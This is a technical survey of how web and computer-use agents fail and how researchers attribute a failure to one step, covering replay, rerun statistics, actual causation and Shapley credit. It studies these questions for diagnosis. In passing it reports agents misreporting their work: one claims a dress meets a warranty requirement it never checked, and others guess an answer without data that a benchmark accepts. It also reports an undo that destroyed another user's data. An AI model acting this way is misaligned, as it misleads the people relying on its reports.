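An agent has to notice an error before it can recover from it. Aghzal and colleagues found that 34.2% of GPT-5 nano's actions on live websites changed nothing on the page, compared with 25.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 41.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Repeating the same action more than three times caused 10.4% of GPT-5 nano's failures, even though an action without effect should be easy to spot.

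In the same study, when a subgoal failed, the model could either continue from the last subgoal it had completed or write a new plan. One round of this re-planning substantially raised GPT-5 nano's success rate, although the new plans resembled human plans less than the original ones did. Having seen the site, the model wrote steps it could carry out. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained very little, so the chance to re-plan helps only if the model can use what it has seen.

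Aghzal and colleagues measured how much re-planning helped overall, not how often an agent recovered from a given mistake. Yin and colleagues came closer to testing recovery when they introduced recoverable faults on websites, which sharply lowered the agents' pass rates. But those faults came from the websites, and an agent may find its own errors harder to notice because they appear in its history as correct steps.

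*Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) covers errors that agents make themselves. In one example, an agent had to stop a website from opening when the browser started. The replayed run began with the correct setting, but the agent then failed to stop. When the model OpenCUA took over from that point, it removed Bing from the list of search engines. In another example, an agent trained for recovery noticed that it had mistyped a search, selected the text and retyped it.

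Once the agent notices an error, it must decide how far to go back. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) assigns this decision to a separate prompt, because an error may become visible at a later step than the one that caused it. In the laptop order, the cart shows the wrong name at step 5, but the agent has to return to the results page from step 2. Going back only one step would leave it with the same wrong laptop.

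### Actions that an agent cannot take back

Returning to an earlier page does not necessarily undo the actions taken since. *WebRollback* (2025) gives agents an explicit way to return to an earlier page through its address, but acknowledges that many real actions are difficult or impossible to reverse. *WebOperator* (2025) distinguishes safe actions, which affect only temporary state and are usually reversible, from destructive ones, which change stored data and may have no inverse. It first tries to return to the earlier state in a second browser tab, so a failed attempt does not affect the current page. Some earlier agents instead reset the whole website and repeated their actions from the start, which is possible on a benchmark's private copy but not in a real shop.

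The actions in the laptop order differ in the same way:

| Wrong action | How the agent can reverse it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the wrong product | Goes back to the results | An entry in its history |
| Adds the wrong laptop to the cart | Removes it | An extra that the shop added with it |
| Types the wrong address | Types the right one | Nothing, if it has not submitted the form |
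| Places the order | Cancels it, if the shop allows this | A charge awaiting a refund, or a parcel on its way |

The agent can therefore avoid the fault tree's event K, "never goes back to the right result", only until it clicks "Place order". Before then, it can still prevent the failure by noticing the wrong laptop, but afterward it can only limit the damage. The same is true of payments and deletions. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes the ability to reverse such committed effects as the rarest form of rollback among the systems it covers.

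Even an action with an obvious inverse can become unsafe to undo if something else has changed in the meantime. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) tested this on databases and on git, a system that records successive versions of code. An agent created a table, someone added a row, and the agent then undid its action by deleting the table. This restored the original state exactly but destroyed the new row in both trials. In the git test, another contributor saved a change after the agent had saved its own. The agent's standard undo command then removed the contributor's change from the latest version and left the agent's in place. A check for later changes prevented both errors by postponing the undo. Similarly, an agent that empties a shopping cart to get rid of the wrong laptop risks removing items the customer has added since.

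## Choosing one step as the cause when several went wrong

By the time an agent has bought the wrong laptop, it has usually passed several points at which it could have avoided or corrected the mistake. Anyone who wants to name one step as the cause needs a rule for choosing among them. At least four rules are plausible:

- The first error is the earliest step at which the agent made a mistake, whether or not the mistake affected the outcome.
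- The decisive error is the earliest step whose correction alone would have turned the failed run into a success.
- The last point of recovery is the last step at which some sequence of actions open to the agent would still have completed the task.
- The committing step is the action that puts the wrong result into effect, such as placing an order or sending a message.

In the following order, each rule selects a different step. The shop allows customers to cancel from the confirmation page.

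| Step | What the agent does | Rule that selects it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mistypes the laptop's name and gets no results | First error |
| 2 | Searches again with the right name | – |
| 3 | Aims at the M3 but opens the M3 Pro beside it | Decisive error |
| 4 | Adds the M3 Pro to the cart | – |
| 5 | Approves the cart without noticing the name | – |
| 6 | Enters the right address and clicks "Place order" | Committing step |
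| 7 | Ignores the wrong name on the confirmation page and finishes | Last point of recovery |

Correcting step 1 would have brought the agent to the results page sooner, but it would not have prevented the error at step 3. Correcting step 3 would have led to the right order. A proper cart check at step 5 would have done the same, and at step 7 the agent could still have canceled and ordered the right laptop. Steps 3, 5 and 7 therefore all pass the test for a decisive error, and the rule of choosing the earliest is only a convention. If the cart check is easier to improve than the clicking, a developer should improve the cart check first.

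The committing step, the click on "Place order", was accurate and needs no repair, but it is the natural place to ask the customer for approval. If the shop did not allow cancellations, it would also be the last chance to correct any earlier errors.

### What counts as correcting a step

Many researchers take their definition of the decisive error from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* They introduced Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs by teams of language-model agents, in which one agent acts at each step. Let Z(τ) be 1 if run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ^(t) be the same run with the mistake at step t corrected. The decisive error is then at step

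t* = min{t : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ^(t)) = 0},

where t ranges over the mistaken steps.

Which error counts as decisive depends on what happens after the correction. Zhang and colleagues keep the earlier steps unchanged and have the later actions "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Read literally, this corrects every later mistake too. Correcting the first mistake will then always lead to success, as long as the task was still possible at that point, so the decisive error is the first error. In the order above, it would be the harmless typing mistake.

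The people who labeled the runs instead looked for the most severe mistakes, those that could lead directly to the failure. Under a stricter reading of the definition, someone corrects one step and the agent continues from there with its usual weaknesses. This reading comes closer to what a developer wants to know.

Other studies use the same or similar terms for different rules. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, define the decisive error as the earliest step that introduces the error responsible for the failure, whether or not correcting it would have rescued the run. *DCFA* (2026) contrasts identifying the decisive error with finding mistakes that set off cascades, as in AgentErrorBench, and with marking every error, as in TRAIL. A complete list of errors in the laptop order would contain steps 1, 3, 5 and 7.

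### Runs that no single correction would save

When SeeAct attempted WebSuite's laptop order, it never got past the link in the search results. It also failed every test that tested complex forms in isolation. The failed click stopped the order, but if it had been corrected, SeeAct would probably still have failed at the shipping form. Under the strict reading, the run therefore has no decisive error.

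The transcript cannot show this, because SeeAct never reached the form and so made no mistake there. Applying the literal definition does not show it either, because that means correcting the form along with the link. If a developer fixed only the links, orders would fail at a later stage and the pass rate would barely change.

The failed click is enough on its own to ruin the order, which makes it a minimal cut set with one member. Saving the order requires preventing every event in what reliability engineers call a minimal path set, a smallest group of events whose absence guarantees that the top event does not occur. For SeeAct, that group includes both the link failure and the form failure.

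A run can also contain two errors that would each make the task fail on their own. If the agent buys the wrong laptop, the M3 Pro, and sends it to the wrong address, correcting only one of these errors would not save the task, so this run has no decisive error either. Unlike SeeAct's weakness with forms, both errors are visible in the transcript.

A repaired error causes the opposite problem, because it looks like a cause but is not one. Suppose the agent opens the M3 Pro, goes back, orders the M3 and sends it to the wrong address. The first-error rule selects the click on the M3 Pro, although the agent undid it. CHIEF, the attribution method in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), guards against this. It assigns no responsibility to a mistake if a later step brings the run back to a valid state, and it gives priority to errors that the agent could not reverse.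 This can overlook a repaired error that still contributed to the failure, since a detour of 20 steps may restore the right page and still cause the run to exceed its step limit.

### Actual causation

Philosophers and computer scientists have studied such cases under the name of actual causation, which concerns what caused a particular event rather than what tends to cause events of that kind. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl gave an influential definition in *Causes and Explanations* (2005), which Halpern revised in 2015. It describes a situation by variables and by equations that specify how each variable depends on the others. In the revised version, a set of events is a cause of an outcome under three conditions:

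1. The events and the outcome both happened.
2. Changing the events would have prevented the outcome, if we hold some of the other variables (possibly none) at the values they actually had.
3. No smaller part of the set meets the second condition.

Under the second condition, the failed click on the link is a cause of SeeAct's failed order, but the agent's inability to fill in forms is not. Suppose the order fails if the agent fails at either the link or the form, and the agent can fail at the form only if it gets there. In the actual run it never reached the form, so it did not fail there. If we keep the absence of a failure at the form fixed and change the failed click to a successful one, the order succeeds. Removing the agent's inability to fill in forms would have changed nothing in this run.

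| Case | Decisive error | Actual cause |
|---|---|---|
| Link fails, and the agent could not have completed the form | None | Failed click on the link |
| Wrong laptop and wrong address | None | The two errors together |
| Wrong laptop, repaired, then wrong address | Wrong address | Wrong address |
| Wrong laptop, and the agent never goes back | Wrong click | Each of the two errors |

The answer depends on which variables the analyst includes. Without a separate variable for failing at the form, SeeAct's two weaknesses look like two errors that were each enough to cause the failure, and under the definition they are jointly the cause. Actual causation also explains only what happened. The link did cause SeeAct's failure, but a developer who wants SeeAct to complete orders has to fix the form-filling too.

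### How well people and models find the step

Identifying the decisive error from a transcript is hard even for people. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labeling the runs in Who&When, or about 27 minutes per run. Each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels, and they discussed those cases until they agreed. They judged the effect of a correction by reading the transcript, without rerunning the task, so a method's accuracy on Who&When measures agreement with their joint opinion.

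Zhang and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to find the step in three ways: from the whole transcript at once, one step at a time until it found a mistake, and by repeatedly choosing which half of the transcript contained the mistake. Going step by step found the exact step most often, averaging 14.2% accuracy across short and long runs, with and without the correct answer to the task. Choosing a step at random would have averaged 11.6%.

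The results were more useful in aggregate. In one team of agents, all three methods attributed the most failures to the web-browsing agent, as the experts did. A developer could therefore use the results to decide which component to work on, even though most of the judgments about individual steps were wrong.

Newer models do much better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked several of them the question directly in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. Specialized methods also improved, including CHIEF and SOAP, the method of Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each method found the labeled step. Short runs have at most 10 steps, and long runs have up to 130.

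| Method | Short runs | Long runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 19.1 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4o, step by step, without the correct answer | 15.3 | 8.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, asked directly | 52.4 | 35.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, asked directly | 46.0 | 39.3 |
| CHIEF | 52.0 | 29.3 |
| SOAP, using a model with 9 billion parameters | 47.6 | 34.5 |

The rows are not strictly comparable because some studies tested on only part of the collection. The percentages for the two models asked directly match a test set of 28 long runs, so Claude Opus 4.8's lead over GPT-5.6 Terra there is one run.

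One reason for the errors is that the consequences of a mistake are often easier to see than the mistake. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues call this downstream contamination. In their example, a wrong click at step 12 takes the browser to an irrelevant page, and the agent's next steps are failed attempts to recover. A method that scores each step separately tends to select one of those attempts as the cause.

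*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) chooses one step by having a language model map which steps used the results of earlier ones. In one run, an agent retrieved a correct table of films at step 12, a second agent overlooked *Demon Slayer* in that table at step 16, and the wrong count appeared at step 19. DeFA followed these connections and selected step 16, as the experts had.

DeFA found the labeled step in 52.7% of all Who&When runs and came within three steps of it in 71.7%. Without the connections between errors, but with the same candidate steps, exact accuracy fell to 40.2%, so the connections account for much of the improvement. DeFA found the exact step in only 17.2% of runs with 33 to 130 steps. It reached 80.3% on part of Who&When Pro, a newer collection in which researchers planted the errors.

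These runs come mostly from teams of agents answering research questions. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) tested AgentScope on a different collection of runs, AgentErrata. The method found the right step in 28% to 31% of runs, compared with 2% to 4% for a language model asked directly. For computer-use agents, the two models that labeled failures for *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* disagreed on 74 of the 150 runs. Attributing a failure from the transcript can suggest where to look, but it isn't reliable enough to establish why a long run failed.

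### Comparing failed runs with successful ones

A judge who reads a transcript has to infer what each step accomplished, so Chung, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, built websites that record it. Their benchmark, WebStep, has 1,800 tasks on 10 sites, including a shop, a mail program and a housing site. The agent sees and clicks ordinary pages, but a formal model generates each page and tracks the semantic state: where the agent is, which filters it has set and which details the site has shown it. The record is exact because the pages come from the model. It groups clicks and keystrokes into single semantic actions, such as a search.

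Exactly one item satisfies each task. Many tasks also include decoys that look right in a list of results and can be ruled out only by opening their pages. The researchers sort the semantic actions into five skills: search, filter, inspect (open an item), navigate and commit (change something to complete the task, such as adding an item to the cart).

To locate a failure, they compare a failed run with a successful run of the same task, which may come from another agent. They find the last semantic state that both runs visited and look at what each agent did next. There are three kinds of divergence:

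- In a wrong branch, the two runs take different actions, and neither action is a commit.
- In a delayed commit, the successful run commits, but the failed run carries on with something else.
- In a premature commit, the failed run commits while the successful run continues to gather information.

UI-TARS made the third kind of mistake when it had to find a dress with a two-year warranty. It opened the page for a plausible dress, added the dress to the cart without scrolling down to the warranty, and reported that it met the requirement.

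The next table gives the most common action in each category: the first wrong action after a wrong branch, the extra action after a delayed commit, and the action the agent skipped before a premature commit.

| Agent | First wrong action | Extra action | Skipped action |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CUA (GPT-5.4) | Inspect, 39% | Inspect, 33% | Inspect, 60% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Inspect, 41% | Inspect, 42% | Inspect, 48% |
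| Fara-7B | Inspect, 34% | Inspect, 30% | Inspect, 45% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | Inspect, 32% | Filter, 65% | Search, 64% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Inspect, 28% | Filter, 40% | Inspect, 47% |

Chung and colleagues found that GUI-Owl's first wrong action was an inspection in 32% of cases and a filter in 24%, the highest filter share of any agent. These figures don't support their description of GUI-Owl as most often going wrong at filtering, which they give as an example of their conclusion that the decisive error differs between agents. The agents differ more clearly in what they do after missing the right moment to finish. The figures for premature commits may come from very few cases, since GUI-Owl's percentages (64, 27, 9 and 0) fit a total of 11 skipped actions.

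The decisive error may come long after the last shared state. If one agent searches for the laptop and another filters for it, their runs separate even though neither has made a mistake. The comparison also requires a successful run, so it can't be used on a task that every agent fails. It identifies what the agent did but not why, since opening the M3 Pro through a slip and opening it because the agent misread the name are the same semantic action.

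### A discrepancy in WebStep's scores

WebStep also divides each task into two stages. Exploration succeeds if the right item is the last one the agent opens before it first commits. Execution success is the share of those runs that go on to complete the task. If every successful run passes through the exploration stage, multiplying the two rates must give the overall success rate. In the main results, the overall rate is higher than the product for all five agents:

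| Agent | Overall success, main results (%) | Exploration × execution, main results (%) | Overall success, average of the 10 sites (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CUA | 82.2 | 75.6 | 80.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 57.9 | 48.7 | 48.7 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 32.6 | 23.4 | 25.8 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 31.9 | 24.2 | 26.3 |
| Fara-7B | 31.4 | 24.3 | 21.9 |

The mismatch seems to come from an error in the main results, not from runs that succeed without passing the exploration checkpoint, for example by committing to a wrong item first and correcting it later. In the results for individual sites, the product matches the success rate for every agent on every site, apart from rounding. Each site has 180 tasks, so the average success rate across the 10 sites should equal the overall rate in the main results, but the average is lower for all five agents. Chung and colleagues do not explain the difference.

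This affects one conclusion the paper emphasizes, that three agents with nearly equal success rates (31% to 33%) behave differently. In the site results, the same agents' success rates range from 22% to 26%, so some of the difference was already visible in the score.

The scoring has a "safe pass" rule that counts a run as a success if the agent finds the right item and gathers enough information but does not take the final action. The researchers added it partly because Fara is trained to stop before entering payment details. On one booking task, Fara found the right apartment, reached the "Confirm and pay" page and stopped. Without the rule, this run would count as a failure even though the agent made no mistake, and anyone looking for the responsible step would end up blaming the agent for following its training.

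### Assigning failures to pages instead of steps

A developer can avoid choosing a step in every run by asking where an agent fails across many runs. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *GUITAR*, group screens into functional states according to what the user can do there to advance the task. The results pages for two different searches may look different but belong to the same state. For each state s, they calculate

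C(s) = successful executions at s / total visits to s,

and they calculate a similar rate for each transition from one state to the next.

The researchers applied this to eight agents on three phone apps and three websites. On average, 20% of the states contained 60.4% of the failures (95% confidence interval: 36.1% to 76.2%). This concentration partly reflects how often agents visit each state. In the three apps and sites with reported visit counts, the busiest quarter of the states accounted for 51.6% of all steps. The graphs are also small, with 7 to 17 states each, so 20% of a graph's states is one to three states.

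The better evidence comes from an attempt to repair these weak points. Giving agents extra guidance only at states with many failures raised their success rate per step by an average of 2.8 percentage points, while giving it at every state lowered the rate by 3.2 points. The 2.8-point gain is probably an overestimate, because the runs used to find the weak states overlapped with those used to test the guidance. With separate runs, the gain was 1.88 points, and the rate rose in 17 of 36 combinations of agent and task, stayed the same in 16 and fell in 3.

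GUITAR scores each step against a recorded correct run, so the agent starts each step from the right page. It can show that an agent is weak at choosing from search results, but not how often that weakness ruins an order or whether a later check would catch the mistake.

### The objection that accidents have no single root cause

Safety researchers have a more basic objection to naming one step. Richard Cook, a physician who studied medical accidents, argued in *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998) that well-defended systems fail only when several faults combine. Hindsight then makes one of them stand out. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argued in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that investigators stop tracing a chain of events at a partly arbitrary point. She prefers to ask why the controls meant to prevent the accident failed.

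The laptop order illustrates both arguments. An analyst could trace the slip at step 3 to the agent's poor aim, its training or a shop that places similar links close together. An analyst following Leveson would instead ask why an order for the wrong laptop could go through. The agent's cart check missed the wrong name, and nobody asked the customer to confirm the purchase.

If an agent never checks its cart, Cook's argument is weaker, and it is reasonable to name the one wrong click as the cause. As developers add checks, a larger share of the remaining failures will require several faults together, so a single label will leave out more of what went wrong.

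Choosing one step can still be practical, because a developer has to change something. Calling a step decisive means only that correcting it would have saved this run, and the failure may have had other causes. The label is misleading if a developer takes it to mean that no other repair would have worked. Listing every step whose correction would have saved the run avoids this. For the laptop order, these are steps 3, 5 and 7, so the developer can choose between more accurate clicking, a better cart check and a review of the confirmation page.

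## Testing an attribution by re-running the task

Replay can test the claim that correcting one step would have saved a failed run. An evaluator restores the run to the moment before the suspected step, changes only that step and lets the same agent continue. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) turned this procedure into a benchmark where agents look up orders, issue refunds and send emails in the simulated back office of an online retailer.

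To restore a run, the software repeats the recorded actions from the start and checks that every result matches the original exactly. A language model that has read the failed run then chooses a step and a single replacement action. The software deletes or shortens free text in that action so the model can't use it to send the agent advice. The agent continues five times after the replacement and five times after its original action. The difference in success rate measures the effect of the change.

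The reruns with the original action are necessary because agents often succeed on a second try. When Canale and Soulis continued runs from randomly chosen steps without changing anything, the agents succeeded 27.7% of the time.

In one failed run, an agent handled a claim for a late delivery, but its email to the customer was missing or incomplete. Thirteen models proposed corrections, including these four:

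| Step | Replacement action | Successes with the replacement | Successes with the original action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | Look up one order | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 34 | Look up a different order | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 42 | Refund a different amount | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| 43 | Send a different email | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Changes at two different steps appear to repair this run, so a successful rerun doesn't show that the corrected step was the only cause. A failed rerun doesn't rule out a step either, because a different correction at that step might have worked. Across 62 failures, the best model's corrections raised the success rate by an average of 51.3 percentage points. Five of the runs still failed with every proposed correction. They may need two corrections, or one that no model proposed.

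### How many reruns a test needs

A single success after a change is weak evidence that the change helped. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied 536 failures by teams of agents on web tasks in *Repair or Resample?*. Restarting the task up to three times repaired 6.90% of the failures. They also reran 54 successful runs three times each, and 85 of the 162 attempts failed. In one task, the agents had to find how often it snowed on New Year's Eve in Chicago. On a rerun, the agents guessed 30% without ever obtaining the weather data, and the benchmark accepted the answer.

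The number of reruns needed depends on how far apart the two success rates are. If p₁ is the success rate without the change and p₂ the rate with it, each arm of the comparison needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

runs. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Telling 30% from 60% therefore takes about 40 runs per arm, and telling 50% from 60% takes about 385.

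With five runs per arm, the result for the first lookup at step 34 (3 of 5 against 0 of 5) could easily be due to chance (two-sided Fisher exact test, p ≈ 0.17). The result for the email is barely significant (p ≈ 0.048). Canale and Soulis can compare models because they average over many failures, but five runs are rarely enough to establish the cause of one failure.

Other methods repair a run by giving the agent advice, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe three of them. DoVer edits a plan or message at a saved step and resumes the run. REFLECT inserts a repair message into the recorded conversation. Its control runs use a placebo or put the message at the wrong step, but they also use a slightly higher temperature (which makes the model's choices more random), and this could account for part of any difference. AgentDebug restarts from the critical step with feedback and allows up to five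 attempts. Even without feedback, an agent with a 20% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once in five attempts 67% of the time, so a fair control needs the same number of attempts.

Luan and colleagues look for suspicious behavior during a run, go back to that point and add an instruction suited to the problem. A single intervention of this kind repaired 20.15% of the failures, compared with 3.73% for a single intervention at a random step without such an instruction. Because the targeted intervention differed in both the step and the instruction, the gain doesn't show how much the choice of step contributed.

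Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, avoid sampling by looking only for the point where the task became impossible for any agent. They use τ-bench, a simulation of airline and retail customer service that scores the final state of a database. Their program replays the agent's recorded changes to the database and finds the earliest one after which the correct actions can no longer produce the required result. This needs no language model, but the agent may have lost any real chance of completing the task long before that change. If the agent only left something out, no such change exists.

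### Correcting the page, the history or both

An early error can affect later steps through the website and through the agent's history, so an evaluator has to decide which of them to correct. Suppose the agent has clicked the M3 Pro by accident and put it in the cart, while its history records that it opened the M3. Restoring the run just before the cart check allows three different tests:

| Laptop in the cart | Laptop named in the history | What the rerun measures |
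|---|---|---|
| M3 Pro | M3 | How often the agent notices the mistake without help |
| M3 Pro | M3 Pro | Whether the false entry was hiding the mistake |
| M3 | M3 | Whether the agent can complete a correct order from here |

The third re-run doesn't test the cart check, because the cart no longer contains a mistake to notice. The history may also be inconsistent with the cart, since it could still describe the M3 Pro's product page. Pakhomov and Nijkamp warn about the reverse combination, in which the evaluator corrects the history but leaves the damage in the environment. An agent might never meet that combination in a real run. To measure the full effect of the wrong click, the evaluator has to restart before it, so that both the page and the history change.

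Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that anyone who blames a failure on part of the agent's history should support the claim with a rerun that changes only that part, or with an estimator validated against such reruns. This standard is demanding, but reading a transcript can't show what the agent would have done with a different history.

### Letting the agent choose again

An evaluator can let the agent choose again at a step instead of supplying a correct action. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) includes this among five interventions. The other four are forcing a particular action, replacing the result of an action, editing the history, and switching to another model from that step onward.

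Shah's single-step method keeps the recorded actions before step k, then has the same agent choose again at step k and continue from there, many times. The step's effect is the difference between the failure rate in these continuations and the outcome of the recorded run. Choosing again at an early step also gives the agent new choices at all later steps, so a harmless early step can appear to have a large effect.

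Shah addresses this with a "point of commitment" rule, which selects the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. This is close to the last point of recovery, so the rule can select a step other than the decisive error.

The action the rule selects also depends on the number of reruns. Suppose an agent opens the wrong laptop in 10% of runs and then misses the mistake in the cart 90% of the time. In a failed run with both errors, letting the agent repeat the cart check would correct the order 10% of the time. With 20 reruns, a bootstrap interval for that effect would usually include zero, so the rule would select the click on the wrong laptop. With 100 reruns, the rule would probably select the cart check.

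In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to real failures by coding agents. They restarted each failed run from many points and estimated V(t), the chance that the agent would succeed if it continued after step t with the steps it had left. The loss at step t is V(t − 1) − V(t). Over a whole failed run, the losses add up to the agent's chance of success at the start.

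In 17 of 47 failures, a single step accounted for at least half of the loss in the agent's chance of success. In one run, that chance fell from 9 in 32 to 0 in 32 after an ordinary search command led the agent to the wrong part of the code. In the other 30 failures, the loss was spread over several steps.

The measurements took an average of 331 continuations per failure. In simulated repetitions, the procedure still found the exact step with the largest drop only 28% of the time. The researchers consider the point of no return more reliable, because their method keeps sampling until it can show statistically that success has become unlikely.

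When four language models were also asked to name the first mistake, only 7 of their 188 answers pointed to the step with the largest drop in the agent's chance of success. At 66% of the labeled steps, that chance did not fall at all. Those labels could still be right. If an agent that reaches the results page almost always picks the M3 Pro, its chance of success is already near zero before the click. The click then causes almost no drop, although correcting it would fix the order.

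Letting the agent choose again works best for occasional errors, while supplying a correct action also works for habitual ones. Accordingly, Shen and colleagues used tasks on which the agent succeeded in two to six of eight attempts, and Canale and Soulis used failures that the agent usually repeated.

### Dividing the credit between two errors

When two errors cause a failure together, the effects of the individual steps can add up to more than their combined effect. Shah therefore also calculates Shapley values, which are used in game theory to divide a joint result among the players who produced it. The calculation treats the steps of the run as players. It adds the recorded actions one at a time, in every possible order, and gives each step its average contribution to the chance of failure.

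Take the failed order with the wrong click and the missed cart check, using the same rates of 10% and 90%, and assume that nothing else goes wrong. The evaluator keeps some of the recorded errors fixed and lets the agent choose again at the other steps:

| Recorded errors kept fixed | Chance that the order fails |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09 |
| Wrong click | 0.90 |
| Missed check | 0.10 |
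| Both | 1.00 |

If the click comes first in the calculation, it adds 0.81 to the chance of failure, raising it from 0.09 to 0.90, and the check then adds 0.10. If the check comes first, it adds 0.01, and the click then adds 0.90. Averaged over the two orders, the click contributes 0.855 and the check 0.055. These sum to 0.91, the difference between certain failure and the agent's usual failure rate of 0.09.

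Other measures give different answers for the same run:

| Measure | Wrong click | Missed check |
|---|---|---|
| Let the agent choose again from this step | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| Loss in the chance of success at this step | 0.81 | 0.10 |
| Shapley value | 0.855 | 0.055 |
| Replace the error with the correct action | 0.90 | 1.00 |

The missed check gets little credit under the first three measures because the agent almost always misses the mistake, so choosing again rarely helps. But a correct check would have saved the order every time. A step with a low Shapley value can therefore still be a good one to repair.

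Shah tested the method on artificial models with known causes. In one, the outcome was bad only if two particular steps both went wrong. The estimated shares were 0.44 and 0.45 for those steps and almost zero for a third, irrelevant step. The estimated total was 0.909, and the exact value was 0.91. If the two steps are equally likely to go wrong, the exact total implies that each does so 30% of the time when the agent chooses again, and the exact share of each is 0.455.

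The method has not had a comparable test on real agents, and Shah leaves out tools with lasting side effects. Web tasks are also difficult because the calculation has to combine recorded later actions with new earlier ones. If the recorded run includes clicking a checkbox that appears only on the M3 Pro's page, the agent can't make that click after opening the M3 instead.

### Errors that researchers plant

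Replay can also create failures with a known cause. *Who&When Pro* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) replayed the first part of successful runs exactly, injected one error and let the runs continue. The resulting collection contains 12,326 failed runs from 26 benchmarks. According to *ReCast* (2026), it includes only injections that turned a success into a failure, so each label is based on comparing two executed runs.

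*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) tested whether three language models could find the error planted in each of 311 runs of ALFAgent, an agent that plays text games. GPT-4.1 found it in 58.8% of the runs, Claude Sonnet 5 in 57.2% and o3 in 56.3%. A simple classifier based on word frequencies found it in all 311. The classifier looks at each step separately, so it can't tell when a statement contradicts an earlier step, as when the agent declares a book ready to be placed before finding it. The planted errors must therefore differ in wording from the agent's ordinary steps.

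The researchers injected each error into ALFAgent's runs by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt. The steps after the injection contain no written reasoning, which is another clue to where the error is. Xu and Gao trained four models on the labels from these runs, and all of them reached at least 99.7% accuracy. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps, accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points.

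The AFTraj collection contains both planted and natural errors, so the two can be compared directly. A classifier that saw only the words of the current turn found 65.7% of the planted errors but 20.0% of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of the planted errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. Part of the contrast comes from the tasks, since all the coding failures in the test were planted. But when Xu and Gao looked only at tasks in which agents use tools or act in an environment, the wording still helped to find planted errors but not natural ones.

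A planted error can still lead to a realistic cascade, because the agent itself chooses the later actions. A planted error resembles the accidental click on the M3 Pro, after which an otherwise capable agent has to deal with the wrong page. It is a poor model of a misread order, in which one misreading causes several errors. The collection also includes only runs in which one error was enough to turn success into failure. Accuracy on these runs is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on failures in which the chance of success declines gradually, and most of the failures that Shen and colleagues measured were of that kind.

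### Whether the restored run is the same run

A replay is informative only if the restored state matches the original in the respects that affect the outcome. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this with 24 saved states in a simulated environment whose tools fail at random. They replaced the agent with a fixed script, so a language model could not introduce variation.

Each state was copied five times, and the task was continued from every copy. The copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original continuation in 9 of 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files were identical, but they did not record how far the program had advanced through its sequence of random numbers, so the restored runs met different tool failures from the original. Saving and restoring that position removed every difference, as did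 rebuilding the state by repeating the recorded actions with the same random seed.

Comparing the copies with one another would have missed the problem. Comparing final scores would have missed it too, because the script retried failed tools and always reached the same result. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend restoring a run, changing nothing, and comparing it with the original. None of the earlier replay methods they review comes with a figure for how often the two runs agree.

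Exact agreement between runs is often impossible when the language model runs on another company's servers. In a small check, Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent such a model identical requests with the same seed, and the two answers differed in all four comparable pairs of calls. Success rates can still be compared if the restored agent has the same chance of success as the original one, but not if the replay loses the condition that caused the failure. For example, if a shop's server was briefly down during the original run, a replay on a working server may succeed without any correction.

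Restoration can also fail outright. Shen and colleagues could rebuild 74% of the runs they selected and dropped the rest, mostly because the programs printed values that changed between executions. In one web task studied by Luan and colleagues, Wikipedia answered a request in the original run but rejected it during the replay because there had been too many requests.

### Starting a web task from a clean checkpoint

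An evaluator can't return a live shop to an earlier state, because prices and stock change and an order may already have charged a card. Luan and colleagues avoid part of this problem by giving the agents the recorded results up to the chosen step. From then on, the agents use the live site, which may have changed.

An evaluator who runs a copy of a shop on their own server has more control. They can save the database, the browser's cookies, any half-completed form and the agent's history, then restore them together before each rerun. A clean start is even easier in WebSuite's shop, where opening the checkout address for the M3 takes the agent directly to the shipping form with the right laptop in the cart. The address doesn't contain the agent's history, so the evaluator has to supply that separately or leave it empty.

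This makes it possible to test the same step from a clean checkpoint and from the state that the agent produced itself, as ChainSWE did for code. For the shipping form, the evaluator could save each run that reaches the form and continue it under three conditions:

| Condition | Cart | History |
|---|---|---|
| Own state | As the agent left it | The agent's own |
| Clean state | The M3 | A correct history of the same length |
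| Fresh start | The M3 | None |

The score should cover only the address the agent enters, since an agent with the wrong laptop in its cart can fill in the form correctly and still fail the order. A difference between the first two conditions would show that earlier errors make the form harder, and a difference between the last two would show the effect of having any history at all. Spreading the reruns over many saved runs is better than repeating one of them 40 times, because the peculiarities of a single run could affect every continuation.

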